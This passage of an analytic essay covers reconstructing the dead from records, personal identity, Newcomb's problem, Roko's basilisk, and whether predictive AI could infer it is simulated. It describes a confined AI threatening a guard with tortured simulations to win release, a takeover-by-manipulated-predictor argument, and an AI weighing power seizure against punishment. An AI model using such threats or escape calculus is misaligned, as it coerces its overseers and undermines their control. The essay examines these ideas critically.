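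In a reply to Sandberg below his own essay, Cannell agrees that highly exact recreations are infeasible but says he doesn't need them. He thinks some of the most important information about a person is in their inner voice, the stream of silent sentences in their head, and that this voice is very compact. He may be right, but a compact inner voice would reduce X without increasing Y, and Pell wrote down hardly any of those sentences.

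In 2002 Sandberg proposed a much easier standard: a simulation of him would be good enough if it were more like him than any other existing person is. To meet it, the simulation would have to be among the closest billionth of all possible minds, which takes only about 30 bits of information. But a billionth of 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ is still an enormous number of minds, so a simulated Pell could meet this standard and still have the wrong sister, debts and opinion of his employer.

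Shared structure could therefore help much more in reconstructing Ruth than Pell. If her memories and habits came to 10¹⁰ bits, a lifetime of recordings might capture a useful part of them. Even if Pell's came to only 10⁹ bits, his letters would still lack 99.999 per cent of them.

An essay in The New Atlantis predicts that a simulated Isaac Newton would be more of a caricature than an accurate portrait, and raises the case of simulating his mother. It adds that people keep writing biographies of Abraham Lincoln because they can interpret the known facts in so many ways. The count of missing bits supports this objection, but not the essay's further claim that love, shame and creativity can't be reduced to data. If those depend on the state of the brain, a complete description of the brain would include whatever they depend on, though no such description exists for Newton or his mother.

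### Proposals for bringing back the dead

Nikolai Fedorov, the early advocate of technological resurrection, proposed collecting the atoms of the dead. But a complete set of Pell's atoms would add nothing to Y, because a carbon atom from his brain is no different from any other carbon atom, and only their arrangement made the atoms Pell.

In a passage of *Mind Children* quoted by The New Atlantis, Moravec describes superintelligent archaeologists who would start with a person's genetic code, films, handwriting, medical records and the memories of people who knew them. They might also measure deeply buried objects atom by atom. They would infer the rest from other historical facts and their general knowledge of human nature.

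These archaeologists could increase Y. Pell's desk might still hold soot from his fire, flakes of his skin and the marks of his pen. But no analysis of the desk can reveal more information about Pell than reached it, and most of what was in his synapses never affected it. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, and it applies to a superintelligence too.

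Moravec describes the missing parts of a person as "temporarily diffused in the environment". If the laws of physics are reversible, this is true in principle, because the structure of Pell's brain affected the soil and air around it as it decayed. But measuring a few buried objects would not recover information spread across the ground, the atmosphere and space.

In *Quantum Archeology and the Resurrected You*, Cannon (2011) imagines a future historian who traces effects back to causes, using a large enough sample of the world to reach whatever precision she wants. The person she recreates differs from the original no more than you differ from who you were yesterday. This standard is clear, but the scenario assumes that a large enough sample exists and that she can collect it. If the information is in relationships between widely scattered particles, even a large sample might contain almost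 none of it.

The physicist Frank Tipler's proposal needs no evidence about the dead. As Turchin and Chernyakov describe it, a superintelligence uses the energy of the universe's eventual collapse to perform a practically infinite number of calculations and simulate every possible human history. The simulations would include the exact Pell if they included every possible person.

The superintelligence could not tell which Pell was the real one, because picking him out of 2^X possible people takes X bits, the same number it needed to build him. It would also have created every possible version of Pell who never existed. The plan also depends on the universe collapsing, but cosmologists have found that its expansion is speeding up. Sandberg nevertheless suggests that, for an arbitrarily powerful being, simulating all possible past humans might be simpler than reconstructing particular ones.

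Cannell's constrained simulation would work best for people who lived close to the time of the simulation. He expects most of the evidence to come from scanned brains and the future internet. The simulation would become more accurate as it approached the date of a scan, and would match the scanned person exactly at that point. But anyone with a working scan could run the scan without simulating the person's earlier life.

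Scans would be more useful for reconstructing people the scanned person had known. A scan of Ruth's brain might contain a good deal about her grandmother. Pell lived too long ago for this, since someone who met him in 1890 at age five would now be about 141. Running the simulation also adds no evidence about Pell. It can rule out lives that make no sense, but it can't show which of two plausible lives was his if both produce the same letters.

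Turchin wants to simulate everyone together because one fact can be evidence about many people. If a town had a tower, for example, all its inhabitants probably knew about it. This increases Y for each of them but doesn't help to distinguish Pell from his neighbours.

Turchin admits that too little information survives about most people, and his proposals for getting around this build on a thought experiment by Paul Almond. In Almond's scenario, a technician has lost the file containing someone's brain scan and uses a quantum device to fill a new file with random ones and zeros. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, every possible file appears in some branch, including the right one. However, the right file appears in only a minute share of branches, and almost all the others get gibberish or a damaged mind that may suffer.

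Turchin suggests three improvements. The first is to start with a general model of a human mind, so that random settings produce a more or less normal person. The second is to use everything known from relatives and records, and leave only the rest to chance. The third is cooperation between worlds. Suppose Bob's friend was called John Smith, but Bob remembers only that he was John Smith or John Simpson, and tosses a quantum coin to decide which man to recreate. In another world, identical except that the friend was Simpson, another Bob does the same. Half the branches of each world get a Smith and half get a Simpson, so across both worlds there is as much of each man as there was before he died.

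This works well for one missing bit. If 10¹⁵ bits were missing, Bob's chance of meeting the right friend would be one in 2 to the power of 10¹⁵, and the scheme would need correspondingly many worlds to take part. Turchin recognises that some Bobs might leave the job to others, and that the multiverse might not exist. Cooperation also doesn't increase Y. Bob would have to accept a stranger in the hope that somebody elsewhere is creating his friend. A multiverse large enough for this would presumably contain exact copies of his friend anyway, though Turchin would reply that the share of worlds containing them matters.

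A commenter called MakoYass, whom Turchin quotes, raised another problem. The parts of a real mind fit together because they come from one life, so choosing them separately would create people with inconsistent memories and skills they had never practised. Turchin proposes randomising the life history instead. The simulator might choose at random whether Pell's father lost his job, then let Pell grow up with the consequences, which should produce a coherent man. Turchin says people from the distant past would be "rather typical people for their historical moment", so for anyone who left almost no records, his proposal amounts to a typical simulation.

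Accuracy would also raise a moral problem, because reproducing Pell's life would mean reproducing his pain. Turchin suggests skipping unbearable suffering and simulating only its results. He gives the example of someone who must decide, after a night of toothache, whether to pay for an implant. A simulator could run the whole night to find out what the person decides, or skip it and choose the decision at random. Skipping it spares the simulated person a bad night, but the decision may then differ from the one the original person made.

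### Kurzweil's father and chatbots of the dead

The inventor Ray Kurzweil plans to create a program that would respond to new situations as his father would have. His father, a conductor and music teacher, died in 1970, aged 57. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about Kurzweil, he has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers. He expects an AI to read these, send tiny robots to extract DNA from the grave, and send others into his own brain to collect his memories of his father. It would also collect the memories of anyone else who knew him.

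If each box held 2,500 pages of 2,000 characters, the papers would contain at most about 250 million bits, some 25,000 times as many as Pell's letters. At 10 bits per second, that is over nine months of behaviour. It is still far less than 10¹⁵ bits, and bills tend to repeat the same information. According to the chapter, nobody knows how to extract memories from a living brain.

Kurzweil has a less demanding standard. He says talking to the program would eventually feel like talking to his father, and even argues that it would be more like his father than the man himself would be if he were still alive. That last claim makes some sense if he means the father he remembers, since a living man would have gone on changing. But then Kurzweil's memory is both a source for the program and the test of whether it works. If he has always misunderstood why his father gave up a job, the program could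 repeat the mistake and he would find it convincing.

Turchin and Chernyakov call this sort of result immortality-for-others, because it satisfies the relatives without necessarily restoring the person. Simple versions already exist. In 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting in 2021, addressing the man who shot him. The video imitated his face and voice, but his sister wrote the words, based on what she thought he would have said.

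A chatbot of a dead person is usually made by giving a language model the person's messages, or a description of the person, and asking it to reply in the same style. The best evidence of how accurate these chatbots are comes from replicas of living people. In the 2025 mega-study, the replicas captured only a little of what set each person apart, even though the researchers had hundreds of that person's earlier answers, far more material than the six letters Pell left. A chatbot could still sound much more like Pell than this result suggests, because style is easier to copy than opinions.

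A language model trained only on old enough texts can't give a Victorian clerk ideas that nobody had in 1850, as a modern chatbot might. Levine and colleagues' model learned from texts written up to 1930, so it could still give Pell opinions about aeroplanes. The training texts for Grigorian's model stop at 1875. Given Pell's letters, either model could write a seventh in period English, though the letter from Grigorian's might not make much sense. About 10,000 bits of the imitation would come from Pell, and the rest from other people's writing.

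A better test would be to build Pell from five of his letters and see how well the reconstruction predicts the sixth. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* suggests a similar test for modern people, in which a simulator would run your life, adjust it whenever it went wrong, and check it against your social media posts. Reproducing a post word for word at the right time would be strong evidence of success, but only if the simulator hadn't used that post to make the adjustments. Otherwise, the simulation may have been tuned to fit the known posts while getting everything else wrong, a problem called overfitting.

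Living people can help to avoid this. Turchin and Chernyakov discuss "sideloading", in which someone models a person during their lifetime and corrects the model by comparing its behaviour with theirs. They mention that people have already tried this with dying parents, using chatbots. Unlike Pell, Ruth could tell such a model when it says something she would never say.

### Would he be the same person?

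Chalmers distinguishes two views of copying a mind into a computer. On the optimistic view, the original person survives as the copy, while on the pessimistic view, the copy is someone new. If a superintelligence rebuilt Einstein from records, an optimist would say that he had woken up, as if from a long coma. A pessimist would say that he was still dead and that the copy was something like a twin.

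The pessimist can point to a case in which a machine copies Dave without harming him. There are then two conscious beings, and the one with the original body seems to be Dave. It is hard to see why destroying that body would turn the copy into Dave. The optimist can imagine replacing one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave seems to survive each step, so he should survive all hundred. If so, perhaps he could also survive the change over an hour, or all at once.

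Chalmers leans towards optimism but is unsure. He reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive being destroyed and rebuilt from new matter by a teleporter, while 31 per cent thought this would be death. A follow-up survey in 2020 asked about uploading, and just over half chose death.

These arguments concern copies that work in the same way as the original, such as Chalmers's rebuilt Einstein. A simulated Pell who only matches the surviving records almost certainly wouldn't work in the same way as the real one. Many optimists think that people survive through continuity of memory and character, but much of this Pell's memory and character would be invented. So someone could willingly step into Chalmers's machine and still deny that the simulated clerk was Pell.

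One of Cannell's readers objects even to a perfect match. Uploading carries a pattern from the original brain to the computer, whereas an unrelated process that happened to produce the same pattern would have no connection to the person who died. The reply is that identical computer files are the same however they came about, because bits carry no record of their history. A Pell simulated to match the records falls between an upload and an unrelated match. His letters connect him to the real Pell, but his invented memories could be correct only by luck.

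Under Turchin's test, a copy is the same person as the original if he couldn't tell from his own experiences that he was a copy, even if he could somehow compare them with the original's. The Pell who matches the records would believe he was Edward Pell, but the comparison would show that he wasn't as soon as he remembered the wrong sister.

Cannell and some of his readers prefer to treat identity as a matter of degree. One reader, who had suffered a stroke, says he has less in common with himself at age two than with the person he is arguing with. People do change enormously and remain the same person in the ordinary sense. But the two-year-old grew into the man, and his early life helped cause what came later. The unrecorded parts of the real Pell's life did not influence the parts invented for the simulated Pell.

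Suppose a simulator made two versions of Edward Pell who both wrote the six letters, but one was in debt and the other had savings. Both would match the records, but they would be different people, so they couldn't both be the original Pell. Matching the records therefore isn't enough to make someone Pell.

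## What follows if a predictor might be simulating you?

A superintelligence that could predict Ruth Adler might also reward or punish her according to the choice it expected her to make. Philosophers have argued about a simple case of this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb had invented.

### Newcomb's problem

Ruth is looking at two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take box B alone or take both. Last night a predictor with an excellent record forecast what she would do. It put the million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and left box B empty if it expected her to take both. Ruth knows these rules but not the forecast.

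Evidential decision theory tells her to choose whatever she would be happiest to learn that she was going to choose. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice she makes. If she takes one box, she can expect p × $1,000,000. If she takes both, she can expect $1,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Taking one box is better when

p × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

which means that p must be more than 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one box is worth $990,000 on average and two are worth $11,000. Even at 60 per cent, one box is worth $600,000 and two are worth $401,000.

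An accuracy of 50.05 per cent is barely better than tossing a coin, and a friend who knew Ruth well could probably predict her that accurately. The evidential argument therefore doesn't require an exact simulation of her, or any simulation.

However, the predictor does have to distinguish between people. If 60 per cent of people take one box, a predictor that always forecasts one box will be right 60 per cent of the time. But it will always put the million in box B, so Ruth's choice will give her no evidence about what is in her box. The argument works only if box B is full at least a tenth of a percentage point more often for people who take one box than for people who take both. The 2025 mega-study found a correlation of about 0.2 between replicas and their originals. If that correlation held for this choice, the difference would be roughly 20 percentage points.

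The difference must also remain after Ruth accounts for what she knows about herself. Suppose she learns that the predictor gives the million to everyone under 40, and she is under 40. Her box is full whatever she does, so even an evidential theorist would tell her to take both boxes.

Causal decision theorists think Ruth should take both boxes. They recommend the action that will cause the best result, and nothing she does now can change what the predictor did last night. If q is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

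Evidential theorists reply that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists agree, but say the predictor has chosen to reward a certain kind of person, and it is too late for Ruth to become one. They add that if she had known about the game before the predictor studied her, she should have made herself into someone who takes one box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

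### Could you be the prediction?

Suppose the predictor made its forecast by simulating Ruth in enough detail for the simulation to be conscious, then showing the simulated Ruth two simulated boxes. If she took only box B, the predictor put a million dollars in the real box B.

A woman who remembers being Ruth is looking at two boxes. She could be the real Ruth this morning or the simulated Ruth last night. If she is the simulated one, her choice will cause the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so a causal theorist has to take that effect into account.

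Let s be the probability that she is simulated. If she takes one box, she gains $1,000,000 for the real Ruth with probability s and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − s, so taking one box is better if s is more than one in 1,001. With one real Ruth and one simulated one, s is a half by Bostrom's indifference principle. The expected gain is then $500,000 and the expected loss $500, so causal and evidential theorists agree that she should take one box.

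This reasoning works only if the simulation is conscious. Ruth knows that she is having experiences, so she can't be part of a simulation that has none. The reasoning also requires that she can't tell whether she is the real Ruth or the simulated one. If she knew that the real room had a window and the simulated one didn't, she could find out by checking for a window.

The simulated Ruth's memories don't have to be right, though. If the predictor invented her childhood, she would remember the invented one and have nothing to compare it with. A believable simulation is therefore enough to make Ruth unsure whether she is the simulated one. The predictor needs a more accurate simulation only to make good forecasts.

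The simulated Ruth must also care about the real Ruth's money. She will never spend any of it, and she may stop existing as soon as the predictor has its answer. A Ruth who cares only about what happens to her has little to gain from either choice if she is simulated, and $1,000 to gain from taking both boxes if she is real. If she follows causal decision theory, she should therefore still take both.

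A crude statistical predictor raises none of these questions. The four-variable model from the Fragile Families Challenge just multiplies a few numbers together, so Ruth could not be a simulation inside it. The causal theorist's original answer therefore stands, even if such a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Replicas made with language models are a less clear case. But they imitate a person's answers without reproducing the person's brain processes, so Bostrom's modest assumption about consciousness gives us no reason to think they share the person's experiences.

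Ruth may not know how the predictor works, since many methods could produce a good record. If she thinks there is one chance in 100 that it runs a conscious simulation of her, she has about one chance in 200 of being that simulation. Taking one box then gains $5,000 on average and costs $995. A small suspicion is enough to favor one box because the prize is a thousand times the cost. This sensitivity to the size of the prize is a reason to be careful with such reasoning, since anyone who wants to influence Ruth can invent a larger prize or a worse punishment.

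### A threat from a machine in a box

A commenter on Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) describes a threat made by an AI that researchers are keeping on an isolated computer. The AI tells its guard that unless she lets it out, it will create billions of simulations of her and torture them, and that she may be one of the simulations. The commenter believes that in at least one experiment, a person playing the AI used a similar argument and the guard let him out.

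The AI wouldn't need to know much about the guard, because she couldn't check whether a simulation of her was accurate. But it would need a great deal of computing. A machine as fast as Fugaku could simulate about 4,000 people at once at Moravec's rate, and only four at Bostrom's highest rate. The guard can't use these figures to rule out being simulated, though, because if she is, the computers she knows about may be nothing like the one she is running on.

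But a simulated guard can't release the AI, and if the real guard has already refused, torturing her copies won't free it either. If she is known to switch off any AI that makes such a threat, an AI that can predict her has a good reason not to threaten her.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument about future AI on LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument would supposedly put people in danger.

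Roko imagined a superintelligence that did what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. The sooner such an AI existed, the more good it could do, so Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would lead people to give more, which would make the AI more likely to exist.

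The wiki article *Roko’s basilisk* explains how a threat from an AI that doesn't exist yet could work even though the AI can't send it. The article uses the example of an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Bob's program will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read the program, so she knows what Bob will do before anyone has built him. If she is certain that somebody will build him, she seems to have a reason to pay.

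Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way. When a commenter pointed out that threats of torture would send an angry mob to the developers' gates, he replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Bensinger emphasises Roko's opposition because many later accounts present the argument as an appeal for donations. He also says other LessWrong users promptly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous.

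An AI could punish people who were still alive without simulating anyone, but it would need copies to punish people who died before it existed. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes the popular version, in which the AI threatens to clone you and torture the clone. Someone threatened this way may wonder why they should fear the torture of a clone.

One answer is that the copy would be her. This requires an exact or nearly exact reconstruction and a view of personal identity on which people survive as copies. Ruth's records will probably contain far too little information for such a reconstruction, so the AI would be torturing someone whose memories were partly invented. Ruth might have a moral reason to prevent this, but she would have no more reason to fear it for herself than if the AI threatened a stranger. The AI would also have to find out whether she had ever heard the argument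 and how much she could have given. It could learn almost none of this about someone who left as few records as Edward Pell.

The other answer is that Ruth may already be in a simulation. The AI could simulate huge numbers of people in the early twenty-first century, let them hear Roko's argument, and punish those who gave nothing. It wouldn't need any information about the real Ruth. Believable simulations would be enough, as long as they were conscious and greatly outnumbered the real people who had heard the argument.

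This version avoids the problem of lost information. But if Ruth is in one of these simulations, the AI already exists, and her donation can't help to create it. The AI would be punishing her only so that its threat to the real people of the past was true.

Ruth would also need some idea of how many simulations work like this. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in three that she is simulated, and that one simulated person in a million lives under an AI that punishes people for not donating. Her chance of being such a person is then one in three million. But nobody has any evidence for the second figure. Simulators might have many reasons for running a world like ours, and most don't involve punishing anyone for not donating.

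### Would the AI carry out the threat?

In a 2014 comment quoted in *Roko’s basilisk*, Yudkowsky objects that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. By the time it exists, people have already donated or kept their money, so torturing them, or copies of them, would use resources without changing what they did.

He doesn't think this objection is enough by itself, because it relies on causal decision theory. He had proposed a different theory, partly to solve the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting.

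But suppose the players are identical copies who will certainly make the same choice. They will get either $10 each or $1 each, so defecting seems foolish. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends cooperating in such cases because it treats the two decisions as linked, even though neither causes the other. An AI that followed this theory might similarly regard its decision to punish as linked to the decisions of people who had correctly predicted it. It might then have a reason to carry out the threat.

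Yudkowsky's second objection is that people can't predict the AI well enough. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting against someone who cooperates. Ruth can't rule out a bluff the way Alice did by reading Bob's program, because nobody has designed the AI yet. Her fear will be the same whether or not the AI would punish her, so the AI gains nothing by doing it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody on Earth knows enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even on purpose.

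He also recommends refusing to give in to such threats. If Ruth would never give in, an AI that can predict this has nothing to gain by threatening her. He admitted in 2010 that nobody had formally proved that a rational agent should follow this policy. The post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a consensus on LessWrong that this kind of extortion doesn't work on people, but calls the reasons for it inconclusive. They do fall short of a proof, but Yudkowsky's point about bluffing is convincing because it applies even if his own decision theory is right.

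Another common objection is that opposite threats are equally conceivable. A rival AI might punish everyone who helped to build the first one, or everyone who gave in to blackmail. Ruth can't satisfy them all, and if she has no reason to think one more likely than another, the threats cancel out.

This is a good reason not to single out Roko's AI, but the threats might not cancel exactly. Suppose Ruth gives two chances in a billion to an AI that punishes people for not donating, and one in a billion to an AI that punishes people for donating. If the punishment is a trillion times as bad as losing her savings, donating is still the better choice on average. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God. It is a problem for any theory that multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. The AI's lack of a motive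 is a better reason for Ruth to keep her money.

### Could you earn an afterlife by promising one?

In *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* (2015), the LessWrong user crmflynn offers a hopeful version of this reasoning, suggesting that people who commit to building simulations with an afterlife might raise their own chance of having one. The simulated people would live ordinary lives in a world like ours. When they died, the simulators would move them to a long and pleasant afterlife with everyone they had lost. If our descendants built many such simulations, that would be evidence that civilisations like ours tend to build them, and we should become more confident that we are in one.

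Someone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem might see this as a reason to start building an afterlife. Crmflynn compares this reasoning to Calvinism, in which God has already decided whom to save, but believers still go to church and try to live as the saved would. People who would take both boxes don't think their efforts can affect whether they have an afterlife. But crmflynn argues that they should become a little more confident of one if they learn that other people want to build one, because similar people may have built our world.

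Crmflynn explains that the proposed simulations would contain entirely new people, not recreations of people who have really died, so lost information isn't an obstacle. Personal identity isn't one either, because the simulated person who dies is the one who wakes up in the afterlife. If Ruth is in such a simulation, her dead grandmother is already in that afterlife. In the discussion, Cannell defends recreating people who really lived, which would face both problems.

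A commenter called Lumifer objects that if our world isn't simulated, nothing we do can make it simulated, and if it is, our efforts are unnecessary. When crmflynn guesses that Lumifer would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, Lumifer answers, "Yes, of course." Another commenter, gjm, replies that our decisions can be evidence about what similar societies do without causing anything, but thinks that even great enthusiasm for the idea would justify only a tiny increase in our confidence. Both points seem right.

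Building simulations could instead be evidence that we are real if, as Thomas thinks, most simulated worlds contain no simulations of their own. Crmflynn's argument works best if the simulated people also build simulations.

The link between the two decisions is also weaker than in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has studied Ruth. Our simulators, if we have any, could have decided whether to give us an afterlife without predicting what we would build. Their decision would be linked to ours only to the extent that they resemble us. The commenter V_V compares the plan to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and hoping the other player does the same. That works between identical copies, but we have no reason to think our simulators are copies of us.

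One reader proposes a smaller version of the plan. Suppose Ruth has enormous computing power and will lose her job tomorrow unless a one-in-a-thousand event saves her. She simulates millions of copies of herself as she is today and makes the event happen in every simulation. Almost everyone with her present experiences will then keep the job, so perhaps she should expect to keep it. But the simulations don't change the real Ruth's odds, and she still has a 999 in 1,000 chance of losing her job.

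Another reader argues that if simulated heavens were common, we should expect to be in one already. Suppose every simulated person lives for 80 years and then spends 8,000 years in the afterlife. Only about 1 per cent of their time comes before death, so finding yourself in that 1 per cent looks like evidence against the idea. The objection is strong if you count moments of experience, but it fails if you count people, as Bostrom does, because everyone in the afterlife also had a life before death.

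Crmflynn also argues that the plan may be worth trying even if it is very unlikely to work, because an afterlife could last for trillions of lifetimes. He cites Nozick's belief that people would change their minds about Newcomb's problem if the amount in box A changed. For the evidential argument to work, the predictor would need to be right only 50.00005 per cent of the time with $1 in box A, but 95 per cent of the time with $900,000. But an enormous reward leads to the same difficulty as an enormous punishment, because simulators could just as easily reserve their heaven for people who refused to create simulated worlds.

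They could also build hells, as one commenter on *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* warns. In reply, crmflynn answers that this is a reason to build more heavens, just as adding white marbles to an urn makes you less likely to draw a black one.

Even simulations with a heaven would involve suffering, because each simulated life has to resemble ours before the afterlife begins. The builders would have to put new people through war, bereavement and toothache to improve their own supposed chances of an afterlife. If they left out any common kind of suffering, such as toothache, anyone who had experienced it would know they weren't in one of these simulations.

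## Could a predictive AI conclude that its data come from a simulation, and how far could it predict us?

Ruth Adler had some reason to wonder whether she was a simulation inside a predictor. Some AI researchers worry that a predictor might conclude that its own data come from a simulation, and change its predictions to suit whoever is running that simulation.

A predictive AI is a system trained to predict what data come next. Language models start out this way. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that followed. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare the training data to the output of a camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write things, some of which reach the internet, where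 a company collects and filters them. The language model receives only the camera's output, but it can't predict that output well without some model of the world behind it.

A predictive model must, in effect, weigh hypotheses about hidden causes. Suppose it reads that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it knows that he grew up there, it might infer that an earthquake drove him away. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a powerful model could simulate only the person writing a text, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They expect it to model the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events.

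Different causes can produce the same data. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the security camera, the recording looks normal. In a more extreme case, a good enough simulation of London would produce the same texts as the real city. The predictor can't tell from the texts which one produced them, so its answer depends on how plausible it found each hypothesis before it saw any data.

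### Christiano's argument

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, a well-known way of assigning those starting probabilities, could make a predictor's forecasts badly wrong. The prior, based on Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The predictor discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and adds up the weights of the rest. If programs that print a 1 next have three-quarters of the remaining weight, the probability of a 1 is 75 per cent.

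Suppose the data come from a camera in Ruth's office, and somebody uses the predictions to make important decisions. The straightforward program for predicting the data runs the laws of physics and reads off what the camera records. The laws may take few bits to write down, but it takes many more to pick out one camera on one planet and to say how its picture becomes ones and zeros.

Christiano's rival program runs a different universe, with very simple laws, for so long that intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants realise that their universe may be a program in somebody's universal prior. They simulate other worlds to find people who use the prior for important decisions, and work out what Ruth's camera will record. They then write that recording wherever they think their own universe's output is being read. The program now predicts the camera correctly until the inhabitants write something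 else to influence a decision they care about. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues more briefly that many programs contain agents with preferences, who will try to influence the predictions and will succeed.

If the predictor favours this program, it treats its data as the product of a simulation run by people with aims. The argument compares the lengths of programs, not the numbers of simulated and real people, so it doesn't use Bostrom's indifference principle. Suppose both programs fit the data so far, and the straightforward one takes 300 bits while the rival takes 280. The rival then gets 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much weight. If the rival takes 320 bits instead, it gets about a millionth as much weight and barely affects the predictions.

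Nobody has calculated the length of either program. Christiano thinks the rival program is probably shorter, because its inhabitants find the camera for themselves and the program doesn't need to specify its location. He adds that they don't need to be strongly motivated to carry out the plan. Even a 1 per cent chance that they try it adds about seven bits to the program's length.

### Why "simulated" doesn't mean "altered"

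A predictor could be almost certain that its data came from a simulation and still have no reason to expect anything odd. For example, someone who simulates Victorian London to study its clerks wants them to behave normally.

Suppose a predictor assigns a 90 per cent probability to its data being simulated. If they are, it puts the chance that the simulators would ever alter the data to influence it at one in 100, and it expects that they would then alter one item in a billion. The chance that the next item is altered is 0.9 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 110 billion. The predictor would also need information about what the simulators wanted. If they were as likely to change a "yes" to a "no" as the reverse, the possibility of tampering would give it little reason to shift its prediction towards either answer.

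The danger is greater if the predictor can tell which moment the simulators would choose. On the same figures, the chance of an alteration might rise to nearly 1 per cent when a government asks whether it is safe to give a new AI control of the power grid. Christiano tries to supply the missing premises by considering simulators who look for important decisions to influence. But the assumptions about their aims, their timing and their ability to influence the output then each need a separate defence.

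Bostrom thinks that learning we were simulated should change most of our beliefs only in "slight and subtle" ways and shouldn't stop us making predictions for tomorrow, because the world we observe would still be our best guide to how the simulators set it up. This is good advice for a predictor that knows nothing about its simulators. It doesn't fully answer Christiano's scenario, in which the simulators copy the ordinary world faithfully until the decision that matters, so a long run of accurate predictions is no evidence against them.

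### Could the simulators do it?

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the inhabitants can't find out which parts of their universe the program reads, because nothing they can observe depends on the output. In one example, a small program has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible rules. The inhabitants would have no evidence to choose between them, so if they built a huge beacon, they would be guessing that the program reads it.

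Christiano replies in the discussion that the inhabitants can guess many times at once. They could write the same message in the highest-energy particle collisions, in star-sized clumps of matter and in front of a quadrillion cameras. Most possible rules would still miss the message, but most would also miss an ordinary camera on Earth, and the inhabitants only have to do better than that. The comparison seems right, but it assumes that they would spend enormous effort on something whose results they could never see.

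The usual objection to simulation hypotheses is that they are more complicated, since they describe both our world and a computer outside it. If describing the outside world took 50 extra bits, the hypothesis's prior probability would fall by a factor of about a quadrillion. Christiano's program partly avoids this because it describes only the outside universe and lets the inhabitants discover ours. The *Response* counters that a program might carry out the same search directly, without any inhabitants who could later betray the predictor. Christiano thinks such a program would be longer than a simple universe, but nobody has measured either length.

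Computing power is a more serious difficulty. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce an output or run forever. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the inhabitants can't calculate it either, or simulate anyone who does. They would have to study people who use a practical substitute, which would favour fast programs. Schmidhuber (2002) had already objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing them. A program that simulates billions of years of galaxies before printing its first bit may be short, but it is so slow that a measure favouring fast programs would give it little probability.

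The inhabitants would also find out too late what the predictor does with their program. They would have to simulate a world containing a predictor that is running their own universe, and the copy of their universe inside that simulation always runs slower than the original. By the time the copy reached the moment when the predictor reads their output, the real moment would be far in their past.

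One commenter replies that the inhabitants could take shortcuts. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials trust and exploit those signals without building a copy of the government. This works for the expert, who has met officials before. The inhabitants would have to predict what strangers in another universe will want to know, perhaps billions of years ahead, and nobody has shown that a good enough shortcut exists for that.

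Present language models are even further from Christiano's predictor. A model with half a trillion active parameters performs roughly a trillion operations for each word it produces. At Moravec's rate, that is enough to simulate one human brain for a hundredth of a second, and a million words of reasoning would be enough for less than three hours. Such a model could still write about the possibility that it is in a simulation, and might act on it, but it couldn't test the idea by simulating a universe.

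### An AI that suspects it is being watched

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether an AI might be safer if it suspected it was simulated. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, he uses the term "anthropic capture" for when such an AI tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Unlike a pure predictor, this AI has goals of its own.

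Suppose the AI could gain 100 units of whatever it values by seizing power in the real world, but would lose 10,000 if it tried this in a simulation whose operators punished it. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that it is in such a simulation. Ruth faces much the same choice in Newcomb's problem when she suspects that she is the prediction.

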